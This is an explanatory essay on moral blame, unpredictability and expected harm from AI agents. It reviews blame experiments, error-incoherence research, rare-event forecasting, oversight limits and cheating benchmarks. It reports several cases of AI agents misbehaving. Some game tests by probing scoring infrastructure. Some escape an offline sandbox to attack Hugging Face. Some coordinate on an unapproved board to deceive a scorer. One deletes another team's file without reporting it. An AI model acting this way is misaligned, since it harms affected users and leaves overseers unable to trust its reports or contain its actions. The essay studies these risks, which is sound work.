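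Carro and Lagnado say these results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, since people still held humans responsible for what an autonomous system did. But Matthias and Sparrow argued that nobody would *deserve* the blame, and people can blame somebody who doesn't deserve it. The developer in these stories had also done something clearly wrong. A better study would feature a developer who tested the system thoroughly, released it for good reasons and was still surprised by what it did.

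The final experiment changed only how the story described the machine, replacing "an AI" with a language model that planned the hack and a separate software tool that carried it out. When the machine chose the means, participants blamed the tool (79) more than the language model (70). Average blame for Brown was 28, compared with 50 in the earlier experiment, even though he had made the same request. The two groups took part at different times, and the second was older on average, so the comparison isn't perfect. If the effect is real, a lawyer could make a user look less guilty just by describing the software in more detail.

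### Unpredictable gadgets

People may blame an AI partly because they think it has something like a mind. Carro and Lagnado cite research in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the humans involved less accountable. Older research suggests that unpredictability makes people more likely to see minds in machines.

In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues proposed that people attribute human qualities to things partly to understand and predict them. Most of us know a lot about human beliefs and desires, so we use that knowledge when something puzzles us. They first asked 49 students how often their computers went wrong and how much the computers seemed to have minds of their own. The correlation was 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match. Another 63 students rated whether their computers behaved as if they had beliefs and desires,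 and the correlation with malfunctions was 0.34. But people also get angry with faulty computers, which might explain the results.

The second experiment ruled out some alternatives by keeping the machines the same and changing only how predictable they were. Thirty-two people rated 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that it would do one or the other, with no way to control which. Participants rated the unpredictable gadgets higher on having a mind, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. They also rated these gadgets as less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't simply rating them higher on everything.

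The effect was fairly consistent (*d* = 1.03), but the average rating rose only from 1.69 to 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 7, so people still mostly denied that the gadgets had minds. In later experiments, Waytz and colleagues found that people attributed more human qualities to a machine when they had an incentive to predict it correctly, and that attributing these qualities made the machine seem more predictable. Brain scans suggested that people were not just speaking figuratively but were using processes similar to those they use to think about other people's minds.

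These experiments are small and older than today's language models. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) repeated research on another part of the same theory, which claims that lonely people are more inclined to humanise gadgets and pets, and found insufficient evidence for it. They did not test unpredictability, but their result is a reason to repeat the gadget experiment on a larger scale. Unlike Clocky, a language model can produce fluent English explanations of its behaviour, which may encourage people to see a mind in it however predictable it is.

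If the effect extends to AI agents, it would help explain why a surprising act looks like the machine's own choice, and it would also be a reason to distrust that impression.

### Side effects and intentions

People's moral opinions can also affect whether they think an act was intentional. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a fictional company chairman. The chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment, replies that he doesn't care about the environment, and goes ahead. Eighty-two per cent said he harmed the environment intentionally. Other people heard the same story except that the programme would help the environment, and only 23% said he helped it intentionally. In both stories he knew about the side effect and was indifferent to it.

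Knobe concluded that whether people think a side effect is good or bad influences whether they call it intentional. Others think the difference is more reasonable, because a chairman who goes ahead despite a serious objection shows what he is willing to do for profit, while one who hears of an extra benefit has no objection to overcome.

A direct test on machines would replace the chairman with an AI agent that notices a side effect of its plan and carries on. Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer ran a related study in 2021, comparing people's judgments of a robot, a human and a corporation that made the same decision in a story about farming. Participants blamed the robot less than the other two. According to Longin and colleagues, they also blamed the robot less when the outcome was harmful than when it was neutral. Stuart and Kneer attribute this to people talking loosely about a machine's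 intentions when little is at stake, but applying a stricter standard when someone must be held responsible for real harm.

That is roughly the reverse of what Knobe's chairman case might lead us to expect, but the two results do not directly conflict, because Stuart and Kneer's finding concerns blame and compares harm with a neutral outcome, not with a benefit. Their finding suggests that the same person might describe an agent as "trying to help" after a harmless surprise and as "only a program" after a harmful one.

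### What can these judgments tell us about desert?

A survey can't settle who deserves blame, because most people could be wrong. Carro and Lagnado's results give some reason to think people often are wrong, since it is hard to see why Brown should deserve less blame just because the software he used had two parts. Philosophers who rely on their own intuitions about such cases may be making the same mistakes.

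Popular judgments still matter, because courts often rely on common sense about what caused an injury. They also bear on John Danaher's worry that people will want somebody punished for harm a machine caused and find no suitable target. Carro and Lagnado's participants easily found someone to blame, but when the AI chose to hack, they blamed the AI most, and a court can't easily satisfy people by punishing an AI. Participants in these experiments weren't asked what punishment they would accept instead.

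Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, worries, like Véliz, that treating a machine as a moral agent helps its makers avoid blame. BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm* reports that Hyungrae Noh would instead share responsibility among developers, users and, in some cases, the AI systems themselves. The experiments only partly support Wasserziehr's worry. People blamed drivers and users less when an AI was involved, but they still blamed a careless developer heavily.

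Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree with Wasserziehr that AI can't be morally responsible, because it lacks moral understanding and can't make amends. But they think it is a mistake to dismiss public blame of AI as scapegoating. They suggest treating it as a "diagnostic signal" that shows where the people and institutions around a system have failed. They distinguish three kinds of complaint:

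- **Ignorance.** People say they don't know how the system works or that it "just did it". This suggests that its designers need to explain it better.
- **Diminished control.** People say the system overruled them or wouldn't let them intervene. This suggests that an institution has handed over too much authority and should restore human oversight.
- **Condemnation.** People say the system did something that should never happen. This suggests that its design, training or use breaks a shared moral rule, which a technical repair may not fix.

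Their main example is a lawsuit that patients' families filed in 2023 against the American insurer UnitedHealth. The families allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time but kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every decision. A patient who blames the algorithm may be wrong about who is morally responsible but right that nobody properly reviewed the case, which an investigator can check.

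The proposal also fits the AI Village's thank-you emails. Rob Pike's furious reply was condemnation, and it drew attention to the lack of human approval. But complaints are an unreliable guide to who was at fault. If people's blame depends on how many parts of a system they have heard about, it may reflect the news coverage as much as the failure. Killoran and Park base their three categories on earlier research but don't test whether the categories lead investigators to the right cause. Researchers could test this by sorting public complaints about incidents whose causes are now known and checking how often each kind pointed to the failure that investigators found.

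## What does unpredictability tell us about danger?

Public blame can help investigators find a fault after an accident. Someone deciding whether to release an agent needs to know how much harm to expect from it. For each kind of harmful act, a rough estimate is

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{number of uses}\times\text{probability per use}\times\text{average loss}.$$

If an agent wrongly deletes a customer's file once in 10,000 uses, at a cost of $200 each time, the deletions will cost about $20,000 over a million uses. This total is the same whether or not the agent chose to delete the files, and whether or not anyone deserves blame.

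Insurers already estimate harm in this way. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks. The price doesn't depend on how much blame the terrorists deserve, even though they clearly deserve it.

To reduce expected harm, people have to know what causes it, and knowing the cause also helps them assign blame. If the agent deleted the file because of an unlucky random draw, a second check or a backup would help. If its instructions were ambiguous, the operator can rewrite them. If the agent tends to remove whatever gets in its way, a new instruction may only change what it removes, and its developer may have to retrain it or restrict its access. The same facts help to show whether the operator or the developer was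 careless.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment at the security company Dreadnode in which better instructions substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three different prompts. The harshest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure, which looks more like a disposition than a misunderstanding. Four models cheated more when warned, though chance could explain some of those increases because the 1,518 runs amount to only one for each combination of model, exercise and prompt.

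### Predicting the winner but not the moves

An agent's unpredictability is not necessarily dangerous in itself, since the outcome can be predictable even when the agent's actions are not. A player can be unable to predict the moves of a stronger opponent, such as AlphaGo, and still be fairly sure of losing. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this idea in a 2008 blog post, *Expected Creative Surprises*.

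The weaker player's uncertainty is different from uncertainty about a random process. Suppose the weaker player's guesses are well calibrated, so that moves they consider 30% likely occur 30% of the time. If a device that picked moves at random with those same probabilities replaced the expert, each move would be as hard to predict as before. But the weaker player should expect to do much better, because the device would sometimes make the blunders that the weaker player wrongly thought the expert might make. The device's surprising moves would favor neither player in particular, unlike the expert's, which tend to help the expert win.

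Chess ratings can be used to estimate how well a player will score against an opponent without predicting either player's moves. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points.

If a capable system has good aims, its unexpected choices are mostly welcome. A patient may not understand why an excellent doctor ordered a test, but can still expect it to help. People can't list the moves of a capable system with bad aims in advance and block them, and their failure to think of a way it could do harm is weak evidence that it couldn't find one.

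The argument applies only when the system is skilled at the task and the observer knows its aim. It also assumes that the system pursues that aim consistently, and researchers can measure how consistently it does so. The argument is little help in predicting side effects. In chess, a player's aim is public and the game doesn't affect anything off the board. An agent told to free up disk space will probably free some, but we can't infer from that whose files it will delete.

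### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Two systems can each fail 10% of their tasks in different ways. On a set of 100 tasks, the first always fails the same ten and succeeds at the other ninety. The second has a 10% chance of failing each task on each attempt. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance.

Score a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and let $q$ be the probability of failing a particular task. The average squared error on that task is $q$, which divides into

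$$q = \underbrace{q^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

For the first system, $q$ is 1 on ten tasks and 0 on the rest, so all of its error is bias. For the second, $q$ is 0.1 on every task. Its error of 0.1 is 0.01 bias plus 0.09 variance, so variance accounts for 90% of the error.

The two systems need different precautions. Running each task three times and taking the majority result cuts the second system's failure rate to 2.8% but leaves the first system's at 10%. The first system is safe once its users know which ten tasks not to give it, but until then, anyone who finds one of them can make it fail whenever they like. If a thousand copies of each system attempt one of those ten tasks on the same day, every copy of the first system fails, while about a hundred copies of the second do.

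### Is AI a "hot mess"?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this division to ask how advanced AI is likely to go wrong. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal makes biased errors. A system that is a "hot mess" makes errors that don't further any goal. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i},$$

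where $i$ runs over the questions. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

The models tested were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. Each model usually answered every question at least 30 times. The main measure used the probabilities a model assigned to the options for multiple-choice questions, and the tests its code passed for software repairs.

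The clearest finding was that errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much more incoherent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. With increasing network size, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

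Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal, but there are several reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

Long reasoning may be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A person who doesn't know the answer also tends to think for longer and answer less consistently.

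Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model makes fewer errors of every kind. Suppose the error from variance falls from 0.20 to 0.08, and the rest of the error falls from 0.20 to 0.02. Total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, but incoherence rises from 50% to 80%.

The measure also gives rare acts high incoherence scores. In the squared-error version above, an act with probability $q$ has an incoherence of $1-q$. An agent that sabotages its user in 5% of runs therefore scores 95%, even if it does so for the same reason each time. *Principled Interpretability of Reward Hacking* reports that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated less at board games when they had a viable alternative. Cheating that depends on circumstances like this can look random to someone who averages over them.

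Finally, most of the tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues believe the goals in their tests were well specified, and they worry that bias would dominate if developers trained capable models on badly specified goals. Their study is good evidence that models can fail erratically on long tasks, but weaker evidence against consistent misbehaviour in models that developers reward for the wrong thing. The models they tested are also well behind today's best.

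### Rare acts in a billion uses

Even erratic failures can be predictable in total. If a harmful act has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each use, a billion uses will produce about a thousand such acts. If the uses are independent, the total will fall between about 940 and 1,060 roughly 95% of the time. But a developer would need to run about three million tests before release to have a 95% chance of seeing the act even once.

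Jones and colleagues' forecasting method needs fewer tests. They estimate each test query's chance of producing the behaviour, from the model's token probabilities or from many sampled answers, and extrapolate from the highest values.

Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that for large $n$

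$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose the threshold is one in a million for the riskiest query in 100, and one in 10,000 for the riskiest query in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce the dangerous answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

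Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all test sizes for this task. They underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical method did so in 72%. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different system prompts, with an average error of 5 percentage points for the riskiest prompt.

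With a margin of error of a factor of ten, a forecast of 100 incidents could mean anything from 10 to 1,000. That is precise enough to show that a developer should prepare, but not to set an insurance premium. The method also assumes that the public will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, but attackers adapt and customers find new uses.

The assumption of independence also fails when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Multiplying a single agent's rate by the number of agents could therefore greatly underestimate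 the total, and the incidents would cluster.

### Control against creativity

A developer could make an agent more predictable by letting it do only what someone has approved in advance. But an agent that can send only ten approved messages will never write anything its developer hadn't thought of.

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman examined this tension in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). They wrote about open-ended search, in which a program keeps producing new designs, perhaps including new learning algorithms. They asked whether people can control such a search predictably without losing the creativity that makes it worth running.

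Later work by Hughes and colleagues suggests a partial answer. On their definition, people who study an open-ended system's earlier products get better at predicting later ones, which would let developers improve their safety checks as they go. But studying the products takes time, and overseers will fall behind if a system produces designs faster than anyone can study them.

The conflict is less severe if people control what a system can affect and let it choose its methods. An agent with twenty tools can combine them into about ten trillion different ten-step plans, too many for anyone to approve individually. But if every tool works only on a disposable copy of the data, nobody needs to approve them. In mathematics, a model can look for a proof by any route, because a proof checker will reject any invalid step.

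### Can limits replace prediction?

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people should set more of an agent's limits before it starts work. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved every reply, she might as well not have an agent, but if she only reviewed general patterns, she could miss a breach of confidence. To supplement monitoring, they propose that she write down rules, values and when the agent must ask her, then inspect its records and revise the rules. She would also have to answer for the agent's mistakes even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions.

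Limits of this kind still depend on the agent following them. Technical limits, such as a spending cap or a sealed network, depend on it less. Let $c$ be the most harm the agent can do inside its limits, $f$ the probability that the limits fail, and $L$ the most it could do if they did. Then

$$\text{expected harm}\le c+fL.$$

If an agent has a $50 spending cap with a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, and a failure could lose at most $1 million, the expected harm is at most $150, whatever the agent buys. Two thirds of that comes from the chance that the cap fails. The developer therefore has to predict whether the cap will hold, rather than what the agent will buy.

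That can be difficult, because a capable agent may look for gaps that its developers missed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board to look for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had seen signs of agents breaking out as early as May. Limits can also fail by accident, as when a misunderstanding left Anthropic's hacking exercises connected to the internet.

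An agent can also do harm while staying within reasonable limits. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, for example, had permission to publish blog posts. Limits work best where the possible loss is easy to cap, as with money, storage or database access. They reduce the need for prediction but don't remove it.

### How often do current agents cheat?

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often agents built on 20 models cheat. It averages the share of cheating runs over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that the scenarios use 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that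 another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
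| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

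A model's rate of misbehavior depends heavily on the test. Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of these runs, but it tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in only 1% of the scenarios simulated by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Cheating can also be hard to detect. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants known loopholes in tasks so that software can tell when an agent uses one. AISI treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

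A cheating rate doesn't measure harm either, because harm also depends on how many tasks a model does and how serious the consequences are when it cheats. A model that cheats in 0.8% of ten million tasks does so 80,000 times, while one that cheats in 62.8% of 10,000 tasks does so 6,280 times. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which an automated classifier rated 40.7% negligible and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and people are probably more likely to post about dramatic failures, so the true share of severe cases could be lower. That share could also grow. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models may do more harm when they cheat, even if they cheat no more often.

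### How "creative" and "cheating" distort the count

Incident counts can miss an act that has been described in flattering terms. If a developer records a workaround as creative problem solving, as Anthropic did with the airline upgrade, nobody may ask whether the agent could use the same skill to get around a security rule. The agent's own account can encourage such a description. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale, which suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate solutions. In the UK institute's tests, models asked afterwards about their cheating called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

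The word "cheating" can distort an assessment in the opposite direction. It suggests dishonesty, but the UK institute applies it to any action outside a test's scope or against its explicit rules. NIST, the US standards agency, includes cases in which an agent uses information that the test's designers didn't mean it to have. If finding a published answer online, which only spoils the measurement, counts the same as deleting a colleague's file, a model that takes many harmless shortcuts looks more dangerous than one that takes a few destructive ones.

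Suppose an agent takes an unexpected route in ten of 100 runs. Four of the routes are allowed and harmless, four break a rule without hurting anyone, and two destroy data. A report of "ten creative solutions" leaves out the destroyed data, and a report of "10% cheating" includes four runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. The two destructive runs matter most for estimating today's losses, while the four harmless violations matter for predicting what the agent will do when the same rule protects something valuable. To make both estimates, an assessor can record what the agent did, any rule it broke, who was affected and whether anyone could undo the damage, without labeling the runs "creative" or "cheating."
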